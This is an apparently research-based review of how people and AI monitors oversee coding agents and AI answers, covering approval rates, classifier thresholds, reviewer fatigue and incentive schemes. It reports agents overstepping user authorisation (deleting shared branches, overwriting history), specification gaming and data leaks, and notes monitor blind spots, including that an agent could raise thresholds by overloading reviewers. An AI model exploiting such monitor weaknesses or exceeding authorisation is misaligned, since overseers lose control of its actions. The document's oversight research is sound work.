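The person may have seconds or days to decide. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, where someone can stop an output before it does harm, from slower oversight, where someone reviews many cases together and changes the system. A user who approves a command works in real time. Staff who read the record of a finished session can't prevent what the agent did, but they can see the whole session and take more time.

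### People approving an agent's commands

In manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code asks the user for permission before it runs commands or modifies files. It therefore behaves like a monitor with a very low threshold, interrupting for almost any action that could change something, whether or not the action looks suspicious. Users accepted 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to the company's August 2026 figures.

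A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading the commands they approve. If one command in a thousand is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of commands. Anthropic notes that users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, so they are willing to refuse its proposals. But a user may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, which has little to do with spotting danger.

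The test with dangerous commands is more informative, because the right answer was known. Through a research vendor, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The published totals imply this split:

| | Tester stopped the command | Tester approved it |
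|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 |

If the testers' errors had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have stopped about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, but they stopped 6. As with the lookalike faces, the cases the machine missed were harder than average for people too. Adding these testers as a second check on every command would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

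The testers had less reason to be careful than most users. They were not working on their own code, and approving the command did no damage. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not what for. A developer protecting a company database might well stop more than 13.6%, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. Anthropic also sells the product and benefits if the agent can run longer without interruption. Still, these reservations don't easily explain a gap as large as 75 percentage points.

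Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. They may have got used to clicking "approve", but some of the decline could also come from differences between people, since someone who clicks through requests without reading them reaches the fiftieth sooner. The figures also don't show whether the testers' sensitivity fell or their criterion became stricter, because they don't include refusals of harmless commands.

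This is discouraging for anyone hoping that frequent false alarms will keep reviewers alert. Users of the manual mode see many requests and almost no harmful commands, and the testers became less likely to stop a harmful command as they handled more requests. The comparison isn't exact, because a permission request isn't a warning, so the testers had no reason to feel that the software had raised false alarms. The rarity of harmful commands alone may have led them to approve nearly everything, just as people seem to clear more scans when cancer is rare.

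Many users also turned the requests off, much as staff at Guam restricted their altitude warning. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that allowed some commands without asking. For most of them, the rule covered a whole programming language, such as Python, which in practice lets the agent run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission requests.

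### One classifier, two operating points

In auto mode, which Anthropic began to make the default in August 2026, a classifier rather than the user reviews the agent's actions. It mainly looks for overeager behaviour, where the agent is trying to help but does more than the user authorised. In one such case, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", and it deleted branches on the shared server.

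The classifier works in two stages. First, a fast filter, instructed to err on the side of blocking, gives a yes-or-no answer to each action. If it flags the action, the same model reviews it, reasoning before it decides. Anthropic measured the errors after each stage, and the last three rows of the table are calculated from its figures. The precision assumes, as in the earlier example, that one action in 1,000 is harmful.

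| | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks missed (1,000 invented cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |
| Sensitivity d′, using the real cases | 2.9 | 3.6 |
| Criterion c, using the real cases | −0.07 | 0.85 |
| Alert precision | 1.1% | 17% |

Much of the difference between the columns comes from a higher threshold for blocking, but d′ also rises because the second stage examines each flagged action more carefully. If Anthropic had only raised the fast filter's threshold until it blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, d′ would have stayed at 2.9 and the filter would have missed about 41% of the overeager actions instead of 17%.

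If the fast filter's alerts went straight to a human reviewer, then out of 100,000 actions, 100 of them harmful, the reviewer would see 93 harmful actions and about 8,500 harmless ones. With both stages, the reviewer would see 83 harmful actions and 400 harmless ones. At two minutes per alert, the work would take about 290 hours with the filter alone and 16 hours with both stages. Sending everything to the reviewer would add ten harmful actions and about 8,100 false alarms. The case for doing so depends on the reviewer staying attentive when only one alert in 92 is real, and Anthropic's testers did not stay attentive through a few dozen requests.

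The 17% figure is rough: it represents about 9 misses in 52 cases, which is compatible with a true rate from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a request to clean up a piece of work doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the work's history. An attentive user could correct these errors, because the user knows better than any classifier what they meant.

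The classifier seems to do far worse on vaguer requests. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a test based on four routine maintenance tasks, such as deleting branches and restarting services, in 128 scenarios that varied in how specific the request was and how much damage the agent could do. The system blocked 27 of the agent's 142 dangerous actions (19%) and 22 of its 111 harmless ones (20%), which is no better than blocking at random.

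The reported rates imply that part of that failure came from 51 dangerous actions that never reached the classifier, probably because the system automatically allows some kinds of action, including edits to files inside the project. Of the actions that did reach it, the classifier blocked 30% of the dangerous ones and 32% of the harmless ones. Another AI model labelled the actions, with some human checking, and it is often debatable whether a vague request permits a particular deletion. The result is more a warning about ambiguous instructions than an estimate of everyday performance.

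Records of everyday use favour the classifier. Anthropic had a model review sessions that its safety systems had flagged and grade how much harm the agent had done and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have done so because their work was riskier.

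Users still make some decisions in auto mode. When the classifier blocks something, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the task or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software returns to manual approval. Users therefore get far fewer requests than under manual approval alone, and each one follows some sign of trouble. The obvious next step is to measure whether people read these requests more carefully, which could be done with the planted commands.

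### Twenty-two monitors compared

Monitors other than Anthropic's classifier also show the trade-off between the two stages. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 language models as monitors on 3,010 samples of AI work. The samples came in pairs, with one acceptable and one unacceptable response to the same task. Some of the unacceptable responses contained insecure code or harmful advice. In others, the AI had let a hint or somebody's opinion sway its answer, or had exploited a loophole in the task instead of doing it (specification gaming). The study had no human reviewers.

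Models that missed fewer bad responses tended to raise more false alarms (correlation −0.54). On the trend line Yang and colleagues fitted, a monitor that misses 10% of bad responses wrongly flags about 45% of good ones, and a monitor that misses half of bad responses wrongly flags about 28%. If only one response in a thousand were bad, about one in 500 of the second monitor's alerts would be real. The researchers mostly chose inexpensive models, several of them from 2024 and 2025, so the best current monitors should do better.

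The monitor that misses 10% has a d′ of about 1.4, and the one that misses half has a d′ of about 0.6. Because they differ in quality as well as threshold, the trend line doesn't show the effect of moving a threshold alone.

When Yang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to be a better monitor, the result was closer to a pure change of threshold. Before training, the model missed 59% of the insecure code and raised false alarms on 29% of the secure code. After training on examples of answers swayed by hints, it missed only 21% but raised false alarms on 67%. Its d′ hardly changed (0.33 before and 0.37 after), while c fell from 0.39 to −0.62, which means the model became more suspicious of code but hardly better at judging it.

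Training the same model on insecure code improved its judgement of insecure code, where it missed nothing and raised false alarms on 3% of the good samples. On specification gaming in code, however, its misses rose from 49% to 86%. Yang and colleagues treat this as a failure to generalise, and it is a serious one for an operator. But false alarms on the same tasks fell from 35% to 6%, which again leaves d′ almost unchanged. The model had learned a higher threshold for flagging anything that didn't look like the problems in its training. An operator who trains a monitor on known problems could therefore unintentionally raise its threshold for unknown ones, and might correct this by adjusting the threshold again.

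The wording of the instructions can also change the monitors' threshold for making an accusation. When Yang and colleagues required the monitors to quote evidence for each accusation, they missed fewer safety violations but raised many more false alarms. This is surprising, because having to give evidence might be expected to make monitors more cautious about accusing.

### The few alerts that reach people at OpenAI

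OpenAI puts four automated layers between its internal agents and the staff who respond to alerts, according to *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026). The layers are probes that read a model's internal activity, a reviewer model, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. The system is meant to let people intervene before an incident gets worse.

Figures from an earlier version of the monitor suggest that human reviewers see few sessions. In that version, described by Tarre (2026) in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, a language model read each coding session after it ended and sent suspicious cases to people. Over five months it covered tens of millions of sessions and produced about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none at the highest level. That is about seven alerts a day, from fewer than one session in 10,000.

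Reviewers with seven alerts a day have time to examine each one, so workload is unlikely to slow them as it did the nurses. But they rely heavily on the lack of an alert as a sign that a session is fine, because nobody can read tens of millions of sessions. A low number of alerts doesn't show how many problems the monitor missed. Many of the 1,000 alerts came from people who were deliberately testing the system, and those tests may have unintentionally had the same effect on reviewers as the planted weapons in baggage screening.

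### Turan's simulation of a tired reviewer

Claude Code's manual mode asks the user about almost everything, while OpenAI's system refers almost nothing to people. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated levels of review between such extremes to find the safest share of actions to send to a person.

The simulation used 125 actions that a coding agent might take. Turan labelled 42 of them safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. A language model gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below the threshold went ahead, and the rest went to a simulated reviewer who became less reliable as the work mounted up. After ℓ reviews, the chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action is

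r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where C is the number of reviews the person can do before getting tired. With C at 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th review, then loses two percentage points with each further review. From the 65th onwards, they catch one dangerous action in five.

| Reviews before fatigue begins (C) | 10 | 25 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safest share of actions to send to the reviewer | 64% | 64% | 72% |
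| Dangerous actions that get through at that share | 56% | 42% | 22% |
| Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees all 125 | 69% | 57% | 39% |

In all three cases, sending everything to the reviewer was worse than sending about two thirds. This result depends on the formula for fatigue, which Turan assumed rather than measured. If the reviewer never tired, the safest policy would be to send everything, because each extra review could only help. Turan presents the peak as a consequence of the model, to be tested on people.

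The figures of 64% and 72% should not guide anyone's settings. Two thirds of the actions in the simulation were dangerous by Turan's labels, so a perfect monitor would also have sent about two thirds to the reviewer. An ordinary agent takes perhaps one harmful action in hundreds or thousands, so the safest share of its actions to send would be very different. Turan also deliberately chose difficult cases, and the monitor could avoid missing dangerous actions only by flagging nearly all the safe ones too.

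Anthropic's experiment, published two months later, provides a rough check on the fatigue curve. Turan's reviewer starts at 100% and never falls below 20%. Anthropic's testers started at about 17% and fell to about 5%, so they did worse when fresh than the simulated reviewer does when exhausted. The decline fits Turan's assumption, but fatigue seems to be only part of the problem, because the testers approved most of the dangerous commands before they had much time to get tired.

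Reviewers may also disagree about which actions are dangerous. Turan had a language model label the actions while playing three reviewers with different attitudes. The pragmatic one called 87 of the 125 actions safe, and the cautious one only 45. Agreement among the three was moderate (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Because a language model played all three reviewers, this doesn't establish how much human reviewers would disagree. It does illustrate a problem for any measure of false alarms, since one manager may want to see an alert that another considers false.

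Neither Anthropic's experiment nor Turan's simulation varied an AI monitor's threshold and measured how carefully people then checked its alerts. Anthropic already has most of what it would need to run such an experiment. It could show some users the alerts from the fast filter and others the alerts that survive both stages, plant the same dangerous commands in each queue, and count how many each group stopped. The second stage also has a higher d′, so using one stage at two thresholds would better isolate the effect of the threshold.

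### People checking an AI's answers

People who judge AI answers face a different difficulty from people who approve commands. They may read an answer carefully and still not know enough to find the mistake. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments that tested whether simple forms of AI assistance would help. The work belongs to the field of scalable oversight, which looks for ways people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

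In the preliminary experiment, 192 people answered difficult questions with two possible answers and could discuss them with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. Half of them also read AI-written arguments for both answers. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who only discussed the questions with it did significantly worse, at 69%, and those who also read the arguments were right 73% of the time. Reading the arguments may have helped a little, but it did not make people more accurate than the model alone.

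The main experiment gave people much more time. In it, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and the invented language Lojban. For each question, they first estimated which answer was right, then read an answer from GPT-4, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without using AI. Half of them also received a list of points to investigate, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. All the freelancers knew that GPT-4 was right most of the time but not always, and it was right on 75% of the questions.

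People with the list gave the right answer 73% of the time and people without it 74% of the time. After roughly 16 hours of research each, they did about as well as someone who had copied the AI. When the AI was wrong, their confidence in its answer rose after they saw it and again after they did their research. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Many participants who found nothing against the answer took that as support for it. One wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct."

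The research helped somewhat. People's confidence rose less when the AI was wrong than when it was right, so they had picked up some signs of error, but not enough to change their minds. The same reasoning could falsely reassure someone who spot-checks unflagged actions.

People given the list of points moved towards the AI's answer less than people without it when the AI was right, but just as much when it was wrong. The list's quality may explain this, because experts thought that only 39% of the suggested points were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. The effect on overall accuracy was not significant, and the harm to accuracy appeared in the first group of recruits but not in the second. Even so, the result suggests that tuning reviewers to be skeptical could make them doubt the AI only when it is right.

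Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an influential 2022 study by Bowman and others, in which people working with a language model outperformed both the model and people working alone. On general knowledge questions, people who answered correctly had exchanged fewer messages with the model (4.5 on average) than those who answered incorrectly (5.6). Hard questions probably lead to longer conversations, so this doesn't mean that talking to the model did harm. But it is consistent with people answering when they knew the answer and otherwise trusting the model. That strategy works as a check on the model only while people know things the model doesn't.

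### Critics that find more flaws and invent more

Neither experiment tested a critic that points to specific flaws. OpenAI had built one in 2024, a version of GPT-4 called CriticGPT that wrote comments on bugs in computer code. Its developers could adjust it to report more bugs, much as an operator can lower a monitor's threshold, but it then also invented more bugs. People working with the critic reported fewer invented bugs than the critic did alone, so they could discard some of its false alarms.

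Code suits this arrangement well because a programmer can often check a reported bug by reading a few lines or running the program. A non-expert checking a claim that a surgical answer overlooks a complication may use all of Recchia's 20 minutes and still not know whether the claim is true. A critic that invents flaws would then either waste the reader's time or persuade them to reject a correct answer. The case for a critic that reports fewer flaws is therefore stronger where flaws are hard to verify.

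Later research has not shown that this general kind of assistance helps people more than just reading the AI's answer. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which an oversight method helped human judges do better than they did when a leading model simply argued for the answer it thought right. That comparison is demanding because judges already do well by deferring to such a model. Methods such as debate have done better in experiments where the AI adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time, which makes deference a poor strategy.

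### Language models as skeptical overseers

An operator can also have another AI model do the judging. *Beyond Accuracy* tested five language models as overseers of an assistant on 19 tasks, such as choosing a French restaurant that met a user's requirements for price, food and service. The overseer saw the recommendation, the candidates and a set of customer reviews. If the recommendation was wrong, one of the reviews always exposed the mistake. The researchers varied how much the assistant appeared to have checked. In some versions it gave only its choice, and in others it added a detailed account of having verified each requirement.

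When the reviews did not identify the restaurant they described, a detailed account made the overseers more suspicious and, at most, slightly more perceptive. The share of correct recommendations they rejected rose from 39% with no account to 60% with a detailed one, while the share of mistakes they missed fell from 1.4% to zero. Their criterion moved from −0.94 to −1.59, but d′ rose only from 2.42 to 2.66.

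The gain in detection is very small. With five models, 19 tasks and three repetitions, 1.4% is about four misses in 285 judgements, and a fall from four to zero could easily be chance. False alarms rose by about 60 in 285 judgements. When half of the recommendations are wrong, as in the experiment, the detailed account is worthwhile only if a miss is at least 15 times as bad as a false alarm. If only one in 1,000 were wrong and the error rates stayed the same, a miss would have to be about 15,000 times as bad.

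These results come entirely from models, and they are the opposite of what the experiments on people found. The AI overseers rejected right answers, while Recchia's participants grew more confident in wrong ones. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, because the overseers were always given the decisive evidence and Recchia's participants had to find it. But an operator should not assume that a change which makes human reviewers more skeptical will also make AI overseers more skeptical, or vice versa.

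The overseers also differed greatly. Qwen3-next-80b, a model with downloadable weights, rejected 58% of correct recommendations when the assistant gave no account and 96% when it claimed to have double-checked the requirement most in doubt. For two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus, the figures rose only from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%. Labelling each review with the restaurant's name helped all five overseers and lowered Qwen's 96% to 65%. In about 60% of the wrong rejections made without labels, the overseer's stated reason was that it didn't know which restaurant a review was about.

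Anthropic's classifier avoids part of this problem because it sees only the user's messages and the agent's actions, not the agent's account of its work. Anthropic designed it this way so that the agent could not talk it into approving something, and found that adding the agent's messages and the results of its actions made the classifier worse at catching overeager behaviour. Showing it only the actions produced the fewest misses, but it then blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Changing what a monitor reads can therefore shift its balance between misses and false alarms as much as changing the threshold an operator sets.

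If an overly suspicious AI overseer passes its rejections to a person, some of them will be false alarms. The person may not be able to filter these out using the overseer's stated confidence. Qwen's average reported confidence was 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it rightly accepted one.

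## Choosing a threshold when the reviewer reacts to it

The usual calculation of the best threshold leaves out the reviewer. Even without an experiment on AI monitors, we can calculate how strongly reviewers would have to react to a new threshold before their reaction changed which setting is best.

### The best threshold for a monitor alone

Botzer, Meyer and colleagues, in *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, give the standard rule. It uses the likelihood ratio β, which is how many times more common a given score is among harmful actions than among harmless ones. The best threshold is the score at which

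β = [(1 − p) / p] × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

The threshold should therefore be strict when the base rate p is low and lenient when misses are very harmful. If both bell curves have the same spread, the criterion is c = ln β / d′.

In the example of 100,000 agent actions, 100 of them harmful, (1 − p)/p is 999. The strict threshold has a β of about 27, so it is the best possible setting if a miss is 37 times as bad as a false alarm. The lenient one has a β of about 1.9 and is best if a miss is about 515 times as bad. If an operator can choose only between these two, the lenient one is better when a miss is more than 160 times as bad as a false alarm, as calculated earlier. If a false alarm only takes two minutes of a reviewer's time, 160 of them take a little over five hours. A leak of company data would surely be worse than losing that time, so the rule favours the lenient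 threshold.

Few people would find the best threshold by intuition. Botzer and colleagues asked 72 engineering students to run a simulated production line and set the threshold of a device that marked faulty products. The students knew how many products were faulty and what each error cost, and they could change the threshold after every ten products. Their thresholds were not optimal, but students who also knew how often the device's signals were right came closest.

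### The best threshold for the monitor and reviewer together

Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled the monitor and its human reviewer as two noisy detectors whose errors partly coincide. They found that the best threshold for the monitor alone is not the best for the pair, because the pair's performance depends heavily on how the reviewer checks. They expected large gains from choosing the threshold with the reviewer's workload in mind. This supports taking the reviewer into account, but it gives no particular reason to make the reviewer skeptical.

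In *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, Conklin, Gao and North (2026) propose a modern version for submarines, where a sailor with other duties watches for cyberattacks on nearly a thousand networked devices. Their system, which they have not tested, would estimate how busy the crew is from data the vessel already records, such as its depth and the number of ships nearby. It would raise the threshold for minor alerts when the crew is busy and lower it when open communications make an attack more likely. They exclude some signals, including how often the displays change, because an attacker could influence them. An operator of AI agents would need the same precaution, or an agent could raise the threshold by keeping the reviewers busy.

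The effect of the reviewer in the running example depends on two numbers. Let a be the share of true alerts that the reviewer acts on, and s the share of the monitor's misses that someone finds by other checks. The monitor and reviewer together then catch this share of the harmful actions:

Ha + (1 − H)s

Suppose first that nobody finds the misses, so s is 0. The strict threshold catches 60a of the 100 harmful actions and the lenient one catches 88a. Since 60/88 is about 0.68, the lenient threshold catches more unless it lowers a by more than about 32%. If reviewers act on 90% of true alerts at the strict threshold, they need to act on only about 61% at the lenient one to catch as many. They would reach 61% even if they dismissed all 28 of the new true alerts, as long as they did as well as before on the original 60. So the lenient threshold can catch fewer harmful actions only if the extra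 alerts make reviewers worse at judging the ones they would have seen anyway.

Sending reviewers more alerts could make them less likely to act on each one. When a new system at a Boston hospital issued many more drug warnings, doctors' acceptance of medium-severity warnings fell by about three quarters, although the screens had changed too. Testers reviewing Claude Code's commands stopped 17% of the dangerous ones early in a session and 5% after 50 or more requests, a fall of about 70%.

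How far *a* falls should depend on whether the reviewer can check an alert. Suppose a reviewer has no other evidence and thinks a miss is *k* times as bad as stopping a harmless action. Under Botzer and colleagues' rule for responding to alerts, this reviewer should act on every alert if precision is above 1/(1 + *k*) and on none if it is below. If *k* is 50, the cut-off is about 2%, so the reviewer would act on every alert at the strict threshold, where precision is 10.7%, and ignore every alert at the lenient one, where it is 1.7%.

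People do go to such extremes when they cannot check alerts. Schuler describes four experiments by Manzey and colleagues (2014) in a simulated chemical plant, where alert precision ranged from 10% to 90%. Participants who could not verify alerts ignored many of them when precision was low. Giving participants a way to verify alerts greatly reduced this cry-wolf effect, even when checking took more effort. But they ignored alerts again when their other task became more demanding.

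A reviewer of AI agents can usually check an alert by reading the record, so the lenient threshold is reasonable if the operator can supply the 170 hours of work it creates. If the same people must review those alerts in the 19 hours that the strict threshold requires, a fall of more than 32% seems likely.

### How much checking the unflagged actions can find

An operator could instead keep the strict threshold and rely on skeptical reviewers to check actions the monitor didn't flag. There are about 99,400 of these, of which 40 are harmful. The lenient threshold would flag 28 of the 40 among about 4,500 extra alerts, which take 150 hours to review. To find as many by checking unflagged actions at random, a perfect reviewer would have to inspect 70% of them, which is about 70,000 checks, or 2,300 hours of work.

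Doubting a silent monitor was much more useful in the cockpit simulation with the gauge, where there was a failure 44% of the time that the miss-prone monitor stayed silent. In the AI example, a reviewer checking unflagged actions would find one harmful action every 83 hours. Even if the reviewer is right to doubt the monitor, each check is about 1,100 times less likely to find a problem than in the simulation. If learning about the monitor's misses led reviewers to check 2% of unflagged actions instead of 1%, they would spend 33 more hours and find, on average, 0.4 more harmful actions.

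Reviewers would do better to check the unflagged actions with the highest scores, but that amounts to lowering the threshold.

Random checks are more useful for measuring the monitor than for catching what it misses. A monitor may give low scores to a kind of harm that its designers never thought of, and only checks that ignore the score give every such case the same chance of being found. But measuring this takes a large sample. If 3,000 random checks found no harm, the operator could be about 95% confident that the monitor was missing fewer than about 100 harmful actions per 100,000. Those checks would take 100 hours.

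Suppose the operator of the strict monitor has another 19 hours of reviewers' time, enough for 560 more checks. The table compares three ways to use that time, assuming that reviewers act on 70% of the harmful actions they see.

| Use of the extra 19 hours | Harmful actions in the extra work | Harmful actions stopped as a result |
|---|---|---|
| Random checks of unflagged actions | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Lowering the threshold to flag another 560 actions | 10 | 7 |
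| A second opinion on the original alerts | 18 | up to 13 |

The 18 harmful actions in the last row are the ones the first reviewer wrongly dismissed. The figure of 13 assumes the second reviewer's errors are unrelated to the first's, which is optimistic because two people may well misjudge the same case. But the second reviewer needs to catch only 7 of the 18 to match the lower threshold.

On the same assumption, when a is below about 83%, an operator gains more from having existing alerts checked a second time than from adding new ones. This counts against lowering the threshold to fix careless reviewing, since careless reviewers would also overlook many of the true alerts among the extra ones.

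### A reviewer who adjusts to the alerts

These comparisons hold a fixed, but a reviewer who notices that most alerts are false has reason to demand stronger evidence. The formula used earlier for baggage screeners can estimate how much, once it includes k, the reviewer's view of how many times worse a miss is. If q is the share of alerts that are real, the reviewer's best criterion is

c = ln[(1 − q) / (kq)] / d′

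The table shows results for the two thresholds and two other arrangements, with a hypothetical reviewer who has a d′ of 2, knows q, never tires, and judges each alert on evidence unrelated to the monitor's score. In one arrangement, the operator adds 100 planted records of harmful actions to the strict monitor's 560 alerts, which raises the share worth acting on from 11% to 24%. In the other, the lenient monitor labels its 560 highest-scoring alerts "high" and the rest "low". The counts of stopped actions exclude the planted records.

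| | Strict | Strict with 100 planted | Lenient | Lenient in two grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items to review | 560 | 660 | 5,080 | 5,080 |
| Share of items that are harmful | 11% | 24% | 1.7% | 11% (high), 0.6% (low) |
| **Both errors equally bad (k = 1)** | | | | |
| Harmful actions stopped | 29 | 40 | 14 | 30 |
| Harmless actions stopped | 10 | 29 | 6 | 11 |
| **A miss 50 times as bad (k = 50)** | | | | |
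| Harmful actions stopped | 58 | 59 | 73 | 77 |
| Harmless actions stopped | 229 | 325 | 718 | 484 |

If the reviewer considers a miss and a false alarm equally bad, moving to the lenient threshold reduces the number of harmful actions stopped from 29 to 14. If a miss seems 50 times as bad, the same move raises the number from 58 to 73. The two thresholds stop equal numbers when a miss seems about 13 times as bad as a false alarm (k ≈ 13).

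An operator would therefore benefit from finding out how reviewers weigh the two errors before moving the threshold. A company might consider a leak hundreds of times as bad as an interruption, but its reviewers may hear complaints every time they interrupt a colleague's agent and rarely hear about a leak. With such reviewers, a lenient threshold could catch fewer harmful actions even if the reviewers had plenty of time.

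Real reviewers probably adjust less than this one. Botzer and colleagues note that people usually move their criterion in the right direction but not far enough. Reviewers also get tired, which the table ignores. Accounting for fatigue would mostly make the two lenient columns look worse.

Planting helps most when the reviewer is too reluctant to act. With a k of 1, it raises the number of real harmful actions stopped from 29 to 40, for about three hours of extra work. With a k of 50, the reviewer already acts on nearly every true alert, so planting mainly causes them to stop more harmless actions. Even a small improvement from planting can match the benefit of lowering the threshold. The next 100 actions below the strict threshold contain two or three harmful ones, so reviewing them would stop about two more if reviewers acted on 70% of the harmful ones. Planting 100 records takes as long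 and would do as well if it raised a from 70% to 73%. The experiments on planted items suggest that a gain of that size is realistic, but they don't show whether it comes from better judgement or only from a greater willingness to act.

### Graded alerts and stated probabilities

Grading improves on the plain lenient threshold in the table because the reviewer can apply a different standard to each group. When k is 50, the reviewer stops four more harmful actions and 234 fewer harmless ones. A reviewer who runs short of time can also finish the high-grade alerts first, and will then have done everything the strict threshold would have required.

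Experiments show smaller benefits. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz asked people to do a tracking task while deciding whether four displayed numbers came from a signal. They found that alerts graded by likelihood could help people divide their attention without necessarily adding to their load. According to Schuler, the experiment had only six students, over about 8,000 trials, and graded alerts helped more than on-off alerts only when the tracking was difficult. In a later sonar simulation by Fletcher and colleagues (2017), displaying how likely each object was to be a target changed people's criterion but did not make them better at telling targets from noise. The three-level cockpit alert discussed earlier had no general benefit either.

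These results are consistent with the table, where the reviewer's d′ stays at 2 and the whole gain comes from adjusting the criterion to each grade. They suggest that people use the grades less than they could. Grading should matter more when there are thousands of alerts and too little time to read them all, a situation closer to AI oversight than to most of these experiments.

Reviewers might also adjust better if they knew how often each kind of output is right. Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, tested this with 60 University of Michigan students, who kept a drifting circle centred on a screen while an automated detector searched drone photographs for a person. To check the photographs, they had to leave the tracking task. One group knew the detector's predictive values (how often it was right when it alerted and when it didn't), another its overall success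 rate, and a third its hit rate and correct-rejection rate. Everyone used both a weaker detector (d′ 1.5) and a stronger one (d′ 3).

| | Predictive values | Overall success rate | Hit and correct-rejection rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silences accepted without checking, weaker detector | 84% | 47% | 38% |
| Silences accepted without checking, stronger detector | 91% | 80% | 60% |
| Detection accuracy, weaker detector | 86% | 84% | 85% |
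| Detection accuracy, stronger detector | 91% | 90% | 90% |
| Combined score, weaker detector | 11.0 | 10.6 | 9.9 |
| Combined score, stronger detector | 12.2 | 12.2 | 11.4 |

When the weaker detector gave no alert, it was right 92% of the time, and students who knew this checked far fewer of those cases. They were no worse at detecting people, and they had more time for tracking. The most skeptical group, which knew only the hit and correct-rejection rates, had the lowest combined scores. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they acted on an alert without checking it.

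Du and colleagues consider the first group's behaviour nearly ideal because the students accepted 84% of silences when 92% were right. But matching the two percentages is not the best strategy. The students couldn't tell which silences were wrong, so checking a few at random would find few of the missed people. If all silences look alike, the best policy is to check all of them or none, depending on how much effort a check takes. The higher combined scores are better evidence that the extra trust helped.

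The hit rate probably misled students in part because they would have needed the base rate to work out how many alerts were real, and people find that calculation difficult. Schuler describes a study in which 48 physicians attempted it for medical tests. They answered correctly in 10% of cases when the information came as probabilities and in 46% when it came as counts of patients. An AI operator could therefore tell reviewers that "about one alert in nine is real" instead of quoting the monitor's 60% hit rate.

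### Paying people to check

A reviewer may know how often the monitor is wrong and still have little reason to check it. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who call this the human-AI contracting paradox. The rarer an AI's errors are, the more it costs to pay someone to keep checking for them. A firm may then sensibly delay adopting the AI, do without oversight and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. Athey and colleagues found something close to the last option in their model of an employer.

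Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, extend the argument to a wide range of payment schemes. In a simple version of their model, the reviewer can give an easy answer, which is wrong in a share m of cases. Effort e is the chance of noticing when it is wrong, and it costs the reviewer e²/2. If the employer pays R for each correct final answer, the reviewer's expected gain is

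R[1 − m(1 − e)] − e²/2

The reviewer's expected payoff is highest when e = Rm. To get an effort of 0.8, the employer must therefore pay 0.8/m for each correct answer, even though the effort costs the reviewer only 0.32.

In the running example, the easy answer to an alert is to dismiss it. At the strict threshold, dismissal is wrong for 10.7% of alerts, so the employer must pay about 7.5 per correct answer to make examining them worthwhile. At the lenient threshold, dismissal is wrong for 1.7% of alerts, and the required payment rises to 46. For unflagged actions, of which one in 2,500 is harmful, the payment is about 2,000. Lowering the threshold to make reviewers doubt alerts therefore weakens their financial reason to examine each one.

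Yin and colleagues prove that no payment scheme based only on the accuracy of the final answers avoids the problem. Random spot checks don't help, because a reviewer who always gives the easy answer will pass nearly all of them. When pay is proportional to accuracy, the cost rises in proportion to 1/m. For more elaborate schemes, they prove only that the cost keeps rising, perhaps much more slowly. The result assumes that employers cannot fine people for mistakes.

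The proof does not cover a bounty for each error found, because that bounty depends on whether the easy answer was wrong as well as on whether the final answer was right. In the same model, a bounty of about 2,000 for each harmful unflagged action would produce an effort of 0.8 at an average cost of only 0.64 per item. But a reviewer would collect it about once in 3,100 items, and few people would work carefully for months for such a rare reward.

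Planted errors let the reviewer earn rewards regularly even when real errors are rare. Yin and colleagues propose making the AI wrong on purpose in a small share of tasks and paying a bonus for each planted error the person corrects. If 5% of items are planted and the bonus is 16, the reviewer again chooses an effort of 0.8, at an average cost of 0.64 per item, however rare real errors become. The table of thresholds assumed that the reviewer cares about planted records, and the bonus gives them a reason to. In simulations of data labelling, combining this bonus with a better choice of items to label cut the budget needed for a given statistical precision by 70% to 80%. The simulated workers followed the model exactly, so the scheme still needs a test on people.

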